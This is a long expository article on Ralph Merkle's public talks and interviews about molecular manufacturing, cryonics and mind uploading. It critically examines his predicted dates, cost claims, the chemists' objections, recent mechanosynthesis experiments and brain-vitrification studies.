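# Ralph Merkle's talks and interviews on nanotechnology, cryonics and the future of intelligence, 2000s to 2010s

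## Who Ralph Merkle is and where he spoke

Ralph Merkle is an American computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, the technique behind most secure communication on the internet. Since the late 1980s he has put much of his effort into two far less settled ideas. One is that machines will build things atom by atom. The other is that medicine based on such machines could revive people kept at very low temperature since their legal death. In the 2000s and 2010s he argued for both before futurists, cryonicists, radio listeners, business executives and a conference of Mormon transhumanists. (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.)

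Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Merkle first described a way to do it in a course proposal in 1974. The two users exchange N puzzles, where N is large, and according to Verisign's *Pioneering Technologies for the Long Term* (2013), an eavesdropper then needs about N times as much work as either user to find the secret. Merkle recalls that an anonymous expert at first rejected his paper as "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". It came out in 1978. The rejection may have influenced his 2001 essay *That's Impossible*, on how good scientists reach bad conclusions.

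Merkle received his doctorate from Stanford in 1979. The later dates come from the biography accompanying his 2006 conference talk, *Nanotechnology and Cryonics*. From 1988 to 1999 he worked on computer security and computational models of molecular machines at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto. He then spent four years as a theorist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and became a professor of computing at Georgia Tech in 2003. He led the information security centre there, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Ralph Merkle, Transhumanist Technologist, to Keynote at 2015 Conference of the MTA* (2015). Since leaving Georgia Tech in 2006, he has been affiliated mainly with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California. He and Robert Freitas, a fellow researcher there, founded the Nanofactory Collaboration to promote the technology.

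Merkle spoke about these subjects as an advocate. He and his wife joined Alcor, the best-known cryonics organisation, in 1989, and he has sat on its board since May 1998. He also lists some twenty pieces in the journal *Nanotechnology*, which he helped to edit for several years. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, and he was open about the Alcor post when he spoke.

### What he was proposing

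Merkle (2015) gave his plainest explanation of nanotechnology in *Science, Technology, and Exaltation*, his keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. He began with the ordinary 3D printer, which squeezes hot plastic through a hole about half a millimetre wide and places it to within about 50 microns (0.05 millimetres). He then described the scanning tunnelling microscope, first built in 1981. Its needle ends in a single atom, and a tiny current between the needle and the surface reveals the atoms underneath. The needle can also move atoms, and researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms on nickel. Merkle asked his audience to imagine combining the two machines, with vast numbers of very small printers replacing one large one and each placing atoms where the design calls for them.

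This is molecular manufacturing, which Merkle also calls molecular nanotechnology. The formal definition on his home page is broader than the printer suggests, and covers systems that can cheaply make most products that a designer can specify in molecular detail. Such systems would need positioning devices, such as computer-controlled molecular robot arms, and enormous numbers of them working at once. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms every second would take about 1.6 billion years to finish it. Merkle names two ways around this problem. In one, the manufacturing machines copy themselves until there are enough. The other is convergent assembly, where many small devices make small parts and successively larger devices join them into larger parts, until the product is big enough to hold. A nanofactory is a proposed machine the size of a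 desktop appliance that would do all this. Merkle calls such systems "today theoretical", and expects the first to be expensive to develop but the products to cost very little.

The printer comparison conveys the idea well but leaves out the hard part. Soft plastic sticks more or less wherever it lands, while an atom stays put in a solid only if it forms the right chemical bonds with its neighbours. The IBM demonstration slid xenon atoms, which hardly bond with anything, over a flat surface. It showed that people could handle single atoms, but not that they could stack them into a machine.

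Cryonics is the older practice, and the cooling it requires can already be done. After a person's legal death, a team cools the body, or only the head, to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C. Merkle described the storage vessel in 2015 as a stainless steel thermos bottle more than ten feet tall. Staff top it up every week, and it would take about three months to run dry. Revival would depend on medical nanorobots, machines about the size of a cell or smaller that would repair tissue from inside. These belong to the same unbuilt technology as the nanofactory, so Merkle usually covered nanotechnology first in his cryonics talks. The Art Bell Archive's *Nanotechnology and Cryonics* (2001) records that he had signed up with Alcor to have only his head preserved. This costs less, and he reasoned that any medicine able to repair the damage of freezing could also regrow a body.

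### The appearances and what survives of them

| Date | Occasion | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2000 | Stanford symposium on machine intelligence | Public, several hundred | Prepared text, video, a listener's report |
| 20 November 2001 | Art Bell's radio show | Late-night listeners | Audio and a summary |
| 2006 | Sixth Alcor conference | Cryonicists | Video, 25 minutes |
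| 25 May 2007 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Academic | Date and title |
| 24 July 2007 | TransVision, Chicago | Transhumanists | A listener's notes |
| 2009 | Singularity University's first executive programme | Business executives | A journalist's account, a video interview |
| 2010 | Interview with Sander Olson | Readers interested in technology | Published interview |
| 3 April 2015 | Mormon Transhumanist Association, Salt Lake City | Religious transhumanists | Transcript and video |
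| 30 April 2017 | Talk on nanotechnology and cryonics | Not stated | Video |

For the Stanford event, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gathered a panel on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Merkle, who came from nanotechnology, joined the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had just published a warning about self-replicating technologies. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Engelbart (2000) passed on to colleagues a notice describing Merkle as "Foresight's own", after the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology.

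The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, dated four days after the event, is an account by an attendee who drove 250 miles to be there. It estimates the crowd at 700 to 800 and places Merkle next to Joy, with whom he argued about the dangers. The writer thought that sentience did not interest Merkle at all and that he had come to recruit for an industry. The account is useful as an impression but poor as a record of Merkle's words, because the writer admits to paraphrasing his speeches, and the paraphrase is half satire. Better sources for his words are the prepared text and video that Merkle lists, and the recordings of the whole panel that the programming magazine *Dr Dobb's* put on the web, according to the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*.

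Art Bell gave Merkle far more time. The broadcast runs two hours and 39 minutes, long enough for Merkle to explain the scale from a metre down to a nanometre before he discussed medicine, cancer and Bell's questions about weapons. Bell's programme, Coast to Coast AM, introduced him as a principal fellow at Zyvex, so he was also speaking as an employee of a company in the field.

Merkle gave two lectures in 2007. One was at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied, among other things, technologies that might destroy civilisation. Its members would have been well placed to question him about risk, but the Oxford Martin School's *Special Lecture* gives only the date and a title, "Nanotechnology: the coming revolution in manufacturing". The notice still places him at Georgia Tech, a year after the date his Alcor biography gives for his departure. The other lecture,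 at the transhumanist conference TransVision, is better documented. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who would sit on a panel with Merkle eight years later, took notes in *TransVision Tuesday Afternoon Session 2* (Cannon, 2007). Merkle explained nanotechnology and then cryonics, in a session that also included a report on Alcor's procedures.

The account of Merkle's talks at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for executives and entrepreneurs, is third-hand. Peterson's *Merkle on nanotech at Singularity University* reproduces a report by Ted Greenwald of *Wired*. The report includes an admission of failure, which Merkle's polished presentations tend to lack. He told the executives that they were not seeing the designs that went wrong, and described a planetary gear so slippery that it would not hold together. Foresight for Development also lists a video interview that Salim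 Ismail, the university's executive director, recorded with him after the talks. Two print interviews appeared around the same time. *Interview with Robert Freitas & Ralph Merkle* (Cryonics, 2008) fills three pages of a cryonics magazine, and Olson's interview followed in 2010.

Cannon's and Greenwald's notes deserve less suspicion than such notes normally would, because Merkle repeated himself. Cannon wrote down a joke, also in the 2015 transcript, that people who sign up for cryonics join the experimental group and everyone else is in the control group. Greenwald heard about a spacecraft that would carry four passengers into orbit for a few thousand dollars, and in 2015 Merkle said the same vehicle would have a total mass of 3,000 kilograms, including fuel and 60 kilograms of structure. On Bell's show in 2001 and again in Salt Lake City, he described a heart-attack patient whom artificial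 red blood cells keep conscious until he reaches the emergency room. A listener's report of one of these set pieces is therefore probably accurate, but Merkle did not rehearse his answers to questions, so only a recording or transcript is reliable for those.

Even the 2015 transcript needs some care. It has "Forsyth Guidelines" for the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology, and at one point has "compressed iron" in the artificial blood cells before correcting it to oxygen. The transcript can be checked against the video, just under 54 minutes long, on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Ralph Merkle* page. The 2017 talk is also on video, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nanotechnology & Cryonics*, but the notice doesn't name the place or the audience.

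Foresight also holds gatherings called Vision Weekends, but no recording, transcript or notes from a Vision Weekend talk by Merkle has been found. The closest source is a page of pictures, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), which shows Merkle and Joy among the guests.

Merkle is also not among the speakers named in Global Future 2045's *Acknowledgements* for its 2013 congress, though the list is described there as "inclusive, but not exhaustive". Nor does his name appear in the titles of the first 333 episodes of Singularity 1 on 1, now Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*. No primary record links any statement of his to either venue.

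### What he told which audience

In Salt Lake City, Merkle said he has to watch his words when he talks to audiences about medical nanorobots. He can promise good health, even extended good health, but he cannot say how long it would last. He then asked for a show of hands from people who wanted to be alive and healthy in 200 years, in 10,000 years, and at the heat death of the universe. He told them that most audiences would not take that well, and that "good health is as far as I usually go."

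Merkle supported the longer promise with an estimate. A ten-year-old child, he said, has about one chance in 10,000 of dying in a given year, and a body that stayed in that condition would last five or six thousand years. His arithmetic holds up, since at that constant risk half of a population would still be alive after about 6,900 years, somewhat longer than he said. The estimate depends on the premise that medicine could stop ageing altogether.

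The remark affects how to read everything else he said in public. On his home page, he promises restored health at least as good as a person had in their twenties or thirties, but gives no lifespan. Alcor's description of the 2006 talk, written or revised in 2011 or later, refers to returning preserved tissue "to good health", even though the talk was for people attending a cryonics conference. Later in the 2015 keynote, he said that revived patients would enjoy a very long and healthy life, and added that he had already explained what he meant by that. In his other talks, "good health" may therefore mean a life much longer than a normal old age, but it need not, since he explained that meaning only in Salt Lake City.

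The Mormon Transhumanist Association had billed Merkle as a "transhumanist technologist", and he framed his talk in Mormon terms. Its title included the word "exaltation", the Mormon teaching that human beings can become like God, and he opened with a well-known couplet on the subject. After estimating that a one-litre molecular computer would have ten times the computing power of all the human brains on Earth, he said, "Exaltation, huh?" He had been presenting the same engineering to other audiences for years.

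With other audiences, he emphasized what mattered to them. He told executives at Singularity University that manufacturing costs would go "through the floor". At Stanford, if the attendee's report is right, he described a household replicator like the one in *Star Trek*. In 2013, according to Verisign, he returned to his original field to challenge the belief that today's public-key cryptography is here to stay. His reason, according to his home page, is that quantum computers would break the systems now in wide use.

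Merkle had the most trouble persuading people about cryonics. According to the summary of the Lifeboat Foundation's *Interview with Ralph Merkle @ Vitalist Bay*, a later, undated conversation, "0.00001%" of people have signed up after decades of advocacy. Merkle told the interviewer that his biggest mistake had been to believe that rational arguments would work.

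## Molecular manufacturing and when he expected it

In Salt Lake City, Merkle began his argument for the nanofactory by citing Richard Feynman, who argued in his 1959 lecture *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* that no physical law prevents people from arranging atoms one by one. Merkle then said that manufacturing had grown exponentially more complex, more precise and cheaper for decades, and that if that trend continued, factories would eventually work with single atoms. He concluded that a focused and well-funded project could build a nanofactory within a few decades.

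Merkle set out the physical premise most fully in an essay from his Georgia Tech years, *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*. He asks whether people can "economically arrange atoms in most of the ways permitted by physical law", and says that either they can or something makes it forever impossible. He argues that anyone who thinks it impossible should be able to say why, and that nobody has. He adds that no one had found a significant error in *Nanosystems*, the 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler worked out the physics of machines that could do this.

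The essay omits an outcome between these two, in which people might learn to place atoms exactly, but only slowly, in a few materials and at great cost. Feynman's lecture does not rule this out, because physical law can permit a structure that nobody knows how to make, or that can be made only slowly and unreliably. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, raised much the same doubt when it reviewed Drexler's work in 2006. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, the Council's committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations but held that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such a factory.

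Merkle based his dates on the trend. He did not derive them in the talk, saying only that the progress of the semiconductor and computer industry made his figure "a plausible number", but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. In 2015 the most advanced chips were labelled "14 nanometres", about 70 times the distance between neighbouring atoms in a solid. If the number of transistors on a given area doubles every two years, their width halves every four. Shrinking by a factor of 70 takes a little over six halvings, or about 25 years, which leads to 2040. This extrapolation is weak because chip makers shrink their patterns with light and etching, and no refinement of those methods would bond one chosen atom to another in three dimensions. The trend can continue that far only if somebody invents a new method, which cannot be inferred from the trend itself.

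Merkle's favourite historical comparison is also a reason not to predict a date by extending a trend. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in the 1830s, yet computers did not begin to change the world until more than a century later. Merkle also noted that engineers could have built a computer in the 1850s from relays, the electrical switches used in telegraphy, but did not do so until the 1930s. Slow progress therefore does not prove that nanofactories are impossible, since a sound idea can go unbuilt for eighty years after it becomes feasible. But nobody in 1850 could have used a trend to predict that relay computers would arrive in the 1930s. Babbage's example also weakens a request for funding, since the British government had paid for one of his earlier machines and he never finished it.

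### The price and the dates

Merkle guessed in 2015 that the whole project would cost a billion dollars, though he did not break that figure down. The first $20 million would go to computational chemists, who would model all the key reactions and structures with standard software, much as Boeing designs its aircraft on computers before building them. He expected mainstream chemists to believe the results because they came from mainstream tools, and the rest of the work would follow the design. By comparison, GiveWell put the amount that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's programme for nanotechnology of every kind, was due to receive in 2015 alone at more than $1.5 billion. The Boeing comparison is generous, because Boeing can check its software against aircraft that have flown, whereas chemists had never seen most of the proposed reactions happen.

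A listener observed that people tend to be overconfident and asked whether Merkle would put his outlook at about 30% likely. Merkle gave no probability. He said someone will develop the technology eventually "because the basic physics is pretty obvious", and that with enough effort they could do it on his timescale. He found it harder to say whether they would, because nobody had put in the money. He was sensible to separate these questions, but his certainty about the eventual outcome rests on physics and doesn't address cost.

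His earlier remarks were vaguer. Mullins (2000) quotes him in *A very cool way to raise the dead* as saying, "We will be among the last generation to die." That would put the necessary medicine within the lifetime of people born around 2000, so it could arrive at almost any point in the century. The Georgia Tech essay's answer to how long the technology will take is "We don't know." In his 2010 interview with Sander Olson, Merkle called a few decades plausible.

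| Year | Date he gave | Condition or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No year; "among the last generation to die" | None stated |
| About 2003 to 2006 | "We don't know" | The sooner work begins, the sooner the benefits |
| 2010 | A few decades; possibly 2030 | 2030 "depends on what we do" |
| 2015, early in the talk | 20 to 25 years, so 2035 to 2040 | None stated |
| 2015, on global warming | Around 2030 | An assumption behind a graph of carbon dioxide |
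| 2015, end of the talk | 15 to 20 years, so 2030 to 2035 | Trends continue; a directed effort would be faster |

Merkle gave no year for molecular manufacturing in his two earliest remarks, so his predictions can be compared only from 2010 on. The earliest date he gave was 2030 in both 2010 and 2015. The three figures in his 2015 talk differ by up to ten years, which suggests that he was not very sure of any of them. Two other advocates, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, were more optimistic. They told GiveWell that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on which approach to take. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty expected it to take longer.

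### Why the money did not come

In 2015, Merkle blamed Bill Joy for the loss of funding to assess whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. He said the National Nanotechnology Initiative originally included some money for this, but it disappeared after Joy published his warning about self-replicating technologies and officials feared a public backlash. According to Merkle, the official position became that the technology was "clearly impossible", because admitting otherwise might put everyone's budget at risk.

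Later events do not fit this well. Joy's article appeared in April 2000. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which told the National Research Council to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". That term need not cover machines placing atoms, so Merkle's side had some reason to feel that Congress had avoided their question. The Council's committee addressed it anyway, devoting four pages of its 2006 review to the feasibility of manufacturing by site-specific chemistry. It wrote that many scientists foresee a long-term future in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure atom by atom. It did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical models.

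Merkle was right that no large American project followed. GiveWell found no focused research effort on the technology in 2015. But his own talk contains evidence against Joy as the main cause. He said that in the 1990s, before Joy had written anything on the subject, the Caltech chemist Bill Goddard proposed to model an assembler and "was turned down, of course". Fear of a backlash may have made officials more cautious later, but it cannot explain that refusal. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about feasibility and how to proceed, while Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard.

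### The chemists' objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known case that the chemistry would not work. He published it in 2001 and defended it in a printed exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that a reacting atom interacts with many neighbours at once, so a machine would have to control all of them. That would take many mechanical fingers, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre wide. He argued that the fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off where the builder wanted it.

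Merkle and Freitas wanted to use the stickiness. In mechanosynthesis, a tool with one reactive end approaches the workpiece in a vacuum, rather than gripping an atom from all sides, and the relative strength of the bonds determines which atoms move. The Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* describes the most basic case. Hydrogen atoms cover the surface of a diamond and keep it from reacting. A tool ending in a pair of carbon atoms pulls one hydrogen away, because hydrogen bonds more strongly to the tool than to the diamond. This leaves a reactive spot where another tool can deposit carbon. The builder has to remove the hydrogen from the first tool before using it again.

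Simulations supported the idea. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, Freitas, Merkle and their co-authors published a model in February 2006 of a germanium-based tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, using more than 100,000 hours of processor time. In the model, the placement succeeded both at room temperature and at 80 degrees above absolute zero.

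Freitas and Merkle gave their fullest reply two years later in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008). In about a hundred pages, they tried to show that a small set of tools could build diamond and also copy itself. According to the notes published as *mechanosynthetic build sequences*, 65 reaction sequences lead both to the repeating unit of diamond and to copies of the tools. Copying matters because Merkle's cheap manufacturing depends on machines that can multiply. One difficulty was that carbon atoms could form rings of five, which disrupt the diamond structure.

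All of this was computation, and the authors built neither the diamond nor the tools. The later study of recharging is, by its own account, the first to work out the best path for a tool in any sequence of this kind. The 2008 paper had therefore specified the reactions before anyone had calculated how to steer a tool through them. Freitas and Merkle's *Positional diamondoid mechanosynthesis* (2012), a US patent on the approach, covers making "additional sets of the selfsame molecular tools". An inventor does not need a working machine to obtain such a patent. Mullins had described Merkle in 2000 as an enthusiast for designing and building molecular machines, and by 2012 Merkle had published many designs. A participant writing in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) dates the last paper in the theoretical series to 2011.

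Other researchers preferred to work with soft materials. In DNA origami, chemists design strands of DNA that fold themselves into a chosen shape in water, so enormous numbers of identical objects form at once without a machine placing anything. Drexler and Jones both told GiveWell that soft materials of this kind were the more promising way forward, while Moriarty favoured scanning probes. But soft materials are less precise. Drexler's concept for a printer made from them would be accurate to about a nanometre, several times the width of an atom, and Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Merkle's laboratory work used hard materials, but he also saw the appeal of self-assembly. According to the report that Peterson reproduces, he told executives at Singularity University that placing one atom at a time uses too many resources, and that a better model was the redwood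 tree, a huge structure that assembles itself.

### What laboratories can build now

The focused project that Merkle said nobody would fund began within a few years. In July 2019 Canada put C$40 million into CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company set up in 2017. Its sister company, which prints banknotes and passports, wanted security features that nobody could forge. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the project would cost C$220 million in total and be the first to do atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. That budget was worth roughly US$170 million, about a sixth of what Merkle had asked for. Henderson (2019) reports in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the project was planned to last five years. The government's announcement does not mention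 Merkle, but he and Freitas are co-authors of the company's papers, two of which credit them with helping to obtain the funding.

Researchers using a scanning tunnelling microscope seldom know the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of its needle. The company's method deals with this old weakness by reversing the roles of the needle and the sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) scattered tall molecules over a flat silicon surface and replaced the needle with a silicon chip that has a small flat area at its tip. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing needle that images the chip, and structures are built on the chip's flat tip.

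The molecule, which is also the tool, has a rigid cage, three legs that attach to the silicon, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. A voltage removes the cap and exposes a highly reactive end. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, bring the chip and the molecule together in tiny steps, and draw them apart. At about four degrees above absolute zero, this removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

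Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) next added atoms, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, then pressed the tool against the gap so that its two carbon atoms stayed behind. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They placed nine such pairs in the shape of an X, and joined new pairs to old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, which no one had reported before. In an eight-atom pattern that took four transfers, each step succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

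Smalley's "fat fingers" problem did not matter for these few reactions because one tool approaching from one side was enough, but stickiness was a real problem. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. That limited them to about five planned steps in a row. They then replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Chemists can evidently control how a tool sticks, at least in the cases they have tried.

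The experiments are also relevant to Merkle's plan to settle the design by computer first. Using a simple model, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that had to break was slightly stronger than the bond that had to hold (5.20 versus 5.14 electronvolts), but in the laboratory the intended bond usually broke. A fuller simulation reproduced the transfer, so modelling was useful, but settling a difference that small took an experiment.

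This is still very far from a nanofactory. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a run of 100 steps has about a 5% chance of finishing without an error. Blue and colleagues did make one simple correction by removing a misplaced silicon atom. Speed is a larger problem. Drexler's design assumes that each device performs more than a million operations per second, whereas the Ottawa researchers stop to take a new image after each approach. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) described the carbon result as a step toward molecular assemblers that does not yet achieve one.

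The company's five-year period ended in 2024, and Merkle's earliest date, 2030, is now about three years away. The Ottawa team still makes its tools in bulk by ordinary chemistry and switches to a fresh molecule after each transfer. Tools that build more tools, the central idea of the 2008 paper, exist only as calculations.

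## Cryonics, uploading and computing power for minds

A delay in developing the nanofactory would harm cryonics less than it would harm Merkle's other promises, because a body can stay in liquid nitrogen until the technology is ready. On his web page *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle names background radiation as the only significant source of damage in storage, which he estimates at about 0.1 rad a year. At that rate, a dose of 600 rads, enough to kill a living person, would take about 6,000 years to build up. The condition of the brain when it enters storage matters far more, and Merkle judges that condition by a definition of death he published in 1992.

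### Death as loss of information

Merkle has since reworded the definition on another page, *Information-Theoretic Death*. A person is dead in this sense only when the structures that hold memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover them even in principle. Legal death is a ruling, and it can be wrong, as when a court declares a lost sailor dead while he is living on a desert island. Clinical death is a doctor's finding that the heart has stopped. A patient who has asked not to be resuscitated can be clinically and legally dead while doctors could still revive him. Neither man has lost the information in his brain, though cremation would destroy it.

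Merkle also compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working when it hits the concrete, but its data are still there in the magnetic pattern on the disk. In Salt Lake City he used the example of a book damaged in a flood, which its owner can either freeze in the hope of restoring it or burn. Both comparisons make the problem look easier than it is, because engineers know how a disk stores data and anyone can recognise print. Nobody yet knows how to read a memory from brain tissue, so nobody can examine a preserved brain and tell whether it could still be restored.

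The next step in his argument, which appears in both Cannon's notes from 2007 and the 2015 keynote, is that cells repair themselves only while they are alive. Once they stop working, damage accumulates and present medicine cannot reverse it from outside, so doctors must preserve function. Medical nanorobots would bring their own tools to a cell that had stopped working, so a future doctor would need only its structure to be preserved.

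This follows if the structure contains everything that matters, and there is some evidence that it does. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory is probably more fragile, as Merkle told the 2007 audience. But the cooled patients' cells stayed alive and repaired themselves afterwards, whereas a nanorobot would have to infer the right repairs from dead tissue.

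### From a kidney to a brain

In the strongest experiment Merkle cited, researchers vitrified a rabbit's kidney with M22, the solution Alcor uses, then warmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit with no other working kidney. The rabbit survived. In 2015 he showed a picture of well-preserved vitrified kidney tissue. These results show that a complex organ can survive vitrification, but because a kidney stores no memories, they don't show whether memories would survive. Merkle opens his page *Cryonics can save your life* with the claim that "Cryonics obviously works." Further down, he concedes that preliminary results on reviving patients, "even on experimental animals, are simply not available."

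On memory, he points to research in which trained nematode worms kept a learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 article that shares an author with the worm study, cautions that nobody has independently replicated the result and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

Mammalian brain tissue has now passed a harder test by regaining function after cryopreservation. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, stored thin slices of mouse hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, in a glass-like state for up to a week. After warming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Bursts of stimulation also strengthened their connections, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning.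 In one pathway, responses rose to 138% of their starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance. The team then vitrified whole brains inside the skull, but only one attempt in three produced tissue fit to test. The brains also shrank to about 70% of their normal mass.

This is better evidence than the kidney, although it concerns the mechanism for forming memories rather than any particular memory. The researchers did not revive a mouse, and their slices last only 10 to 15 hours in any case. They also warn that the work's implications for cryonics are limited, because their mice had none of the damage that comes with dying. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) found near-normal activity in vitrified, lab-grown clusters of human brain tissue, but a similar caution applies.

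Other groups have tried to preserve structure alone. *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, reports that the solution M22 can preserve the fine structure of a whole rabbit brain. M22 also severely dehydrates the brain. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on the study, earlier images of such tissue showed synapses, the junctions between neurons, but nobody could trace the fibres leading to them. The new study included rehydrated human tissue, but the researchers examined it only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the wiring is intact.

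Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids much of this uncertainty. A fixative locks the brain's molecules in place before the team adds antifreeze and cools the brain. Merkle considers information-theoretic death unlikely after this procedure. In 2026 the American company Nectome applied it to pig brains. No brain activity returned, but Future Timeline (2026) reports that researchers could trace the nerve fibres in three dimensions.

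Nectome's result also bears on how long a patient can wait. Merkle thinks delays of up to about 16 hours after death pose a fairly small risk, because studies found that RNA and proteins in rat brains survive that long at room temperature. *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026) quotes Nectome's team as finding that it had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. After that, clotting keeps the fluid from reaching the tissue. Both findings can be true, because a synapse may remain intact for hours in a part of the brain that no preservative can reach.

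### The 85% estimate

Merkle puts the chance that cryonics will work at 85% or higher, provided the patient is well preserved, civilisation avoids a dystopian future, and the expected technology arrives. He very roughly estimates a 10% risk that dementia destroys memories before death, which accounts for most of the remaining 15%.

Somebody deciding whether to sign up also needs to know how likely the conditions are to hold. If each has a 70% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Multiplying by 0.85 gives an overall chance of about 29%. Merkle warns against multiplying linked risks, and he has a point, since a civilisation that collapses will not develop nanorobots either. If the three conditions always held or failed together, the overall chance would be 60%. For it to reach 80% with independent conditions, each would have to be about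 98% likely.

Merkle says that good preservation is perhaps the assumption most open to question, mainly because relatives, coroners or hospital staff may interfere. Neuroscientists have a more basic doubt about whether even a perfectly preserved brain would retain memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them to imagine a perfectly executed aldehyde-stabilised preservation of a laboratory animal. The median estimate of the probability that its brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%, with answers clustering around 75% and 10%. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited took part, so the survey is a rough guide to the field, but it doesn't support Merkle's claim that no scientific argument against cryonics survives "even the briefest scrutiny".

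According to the Lifeboat Foundation, his Vitalist Bay interview covered why his own estimate "hasn't changed since the 80s". The vitrified kidney and the worm experiment both came after that decade. If neither raised his estimate, it presumably rests more on his reading of physics than on the laboratory evidence he cites.

### The control group

Merkle likes to describe cryonics as a clinical trial. Doctors would preserve a number of patients, wait 100 years and see whether the medicine of that time could revive them. People alive now can't wait for the result, so they must choose between the experimental group and the control group. In his table of outcomes, people who sign up live if cryonics works, and die and lose their life insurance money if it doesn't, while people who do nothing die either way.

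But the same table would justify any treatment for a dying patient, however far-fetched, as long as it had some chance of success. The decision depends on the odds and the price. For someone who pays $200,000 and values revival at $10 million, cryonics is worth buying if its chance of success is above 2%, but not at 0.01%. Merkle agrees that people must estimate the chance. He dismisses the comparison with Pascal's Wager, the argument for betting on God because the reward is infinite, saying only that the two are "very different". They do differ, because experiments can improve an estimate for cryonics. Even so, Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, advertises the company's method in *Less Dead* as a "non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics", which suggests that she finds the comparison fair for ordinary cryonics.

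The table also leaves out partial success, such as a patient waking in good health but without much of his memory. Elsewhere, Merkle asks readers how much memory loss they would accept.

### Uploading and the copy

If a computer can take over the brain's work, nanorobots do not need to repair the original. Merkle makes this case in "Uploading", a 1993 article that More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He reasons that the brain is a material object and that computers can model the physics of material objects, so a computer can model the brain. The only known ways to record a brain in enough detail would destroy it, so he proposes recording it after legal death.

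The storage needed to record a brain depends on the level of detail. Recording about 10²⁶ atoms at 100 bits each would take 10²⁸ bits, while recording only the synapses, about 10¹⁵ of them, would take 10¹⁷. The psychologist Thomas Landauer analysed tests of how much people retain from text, pictures and music, and found that they remember about two bits a second, or somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime. Merkle settled on 10¹⁸ bits and expected that a computer with enough capacity would fit into a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century. Researchers still disagree about how much detail is needed, according to *Biostasis*, a 2024 review of preservation and revival. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected the first emulation of a human brain around 2125.

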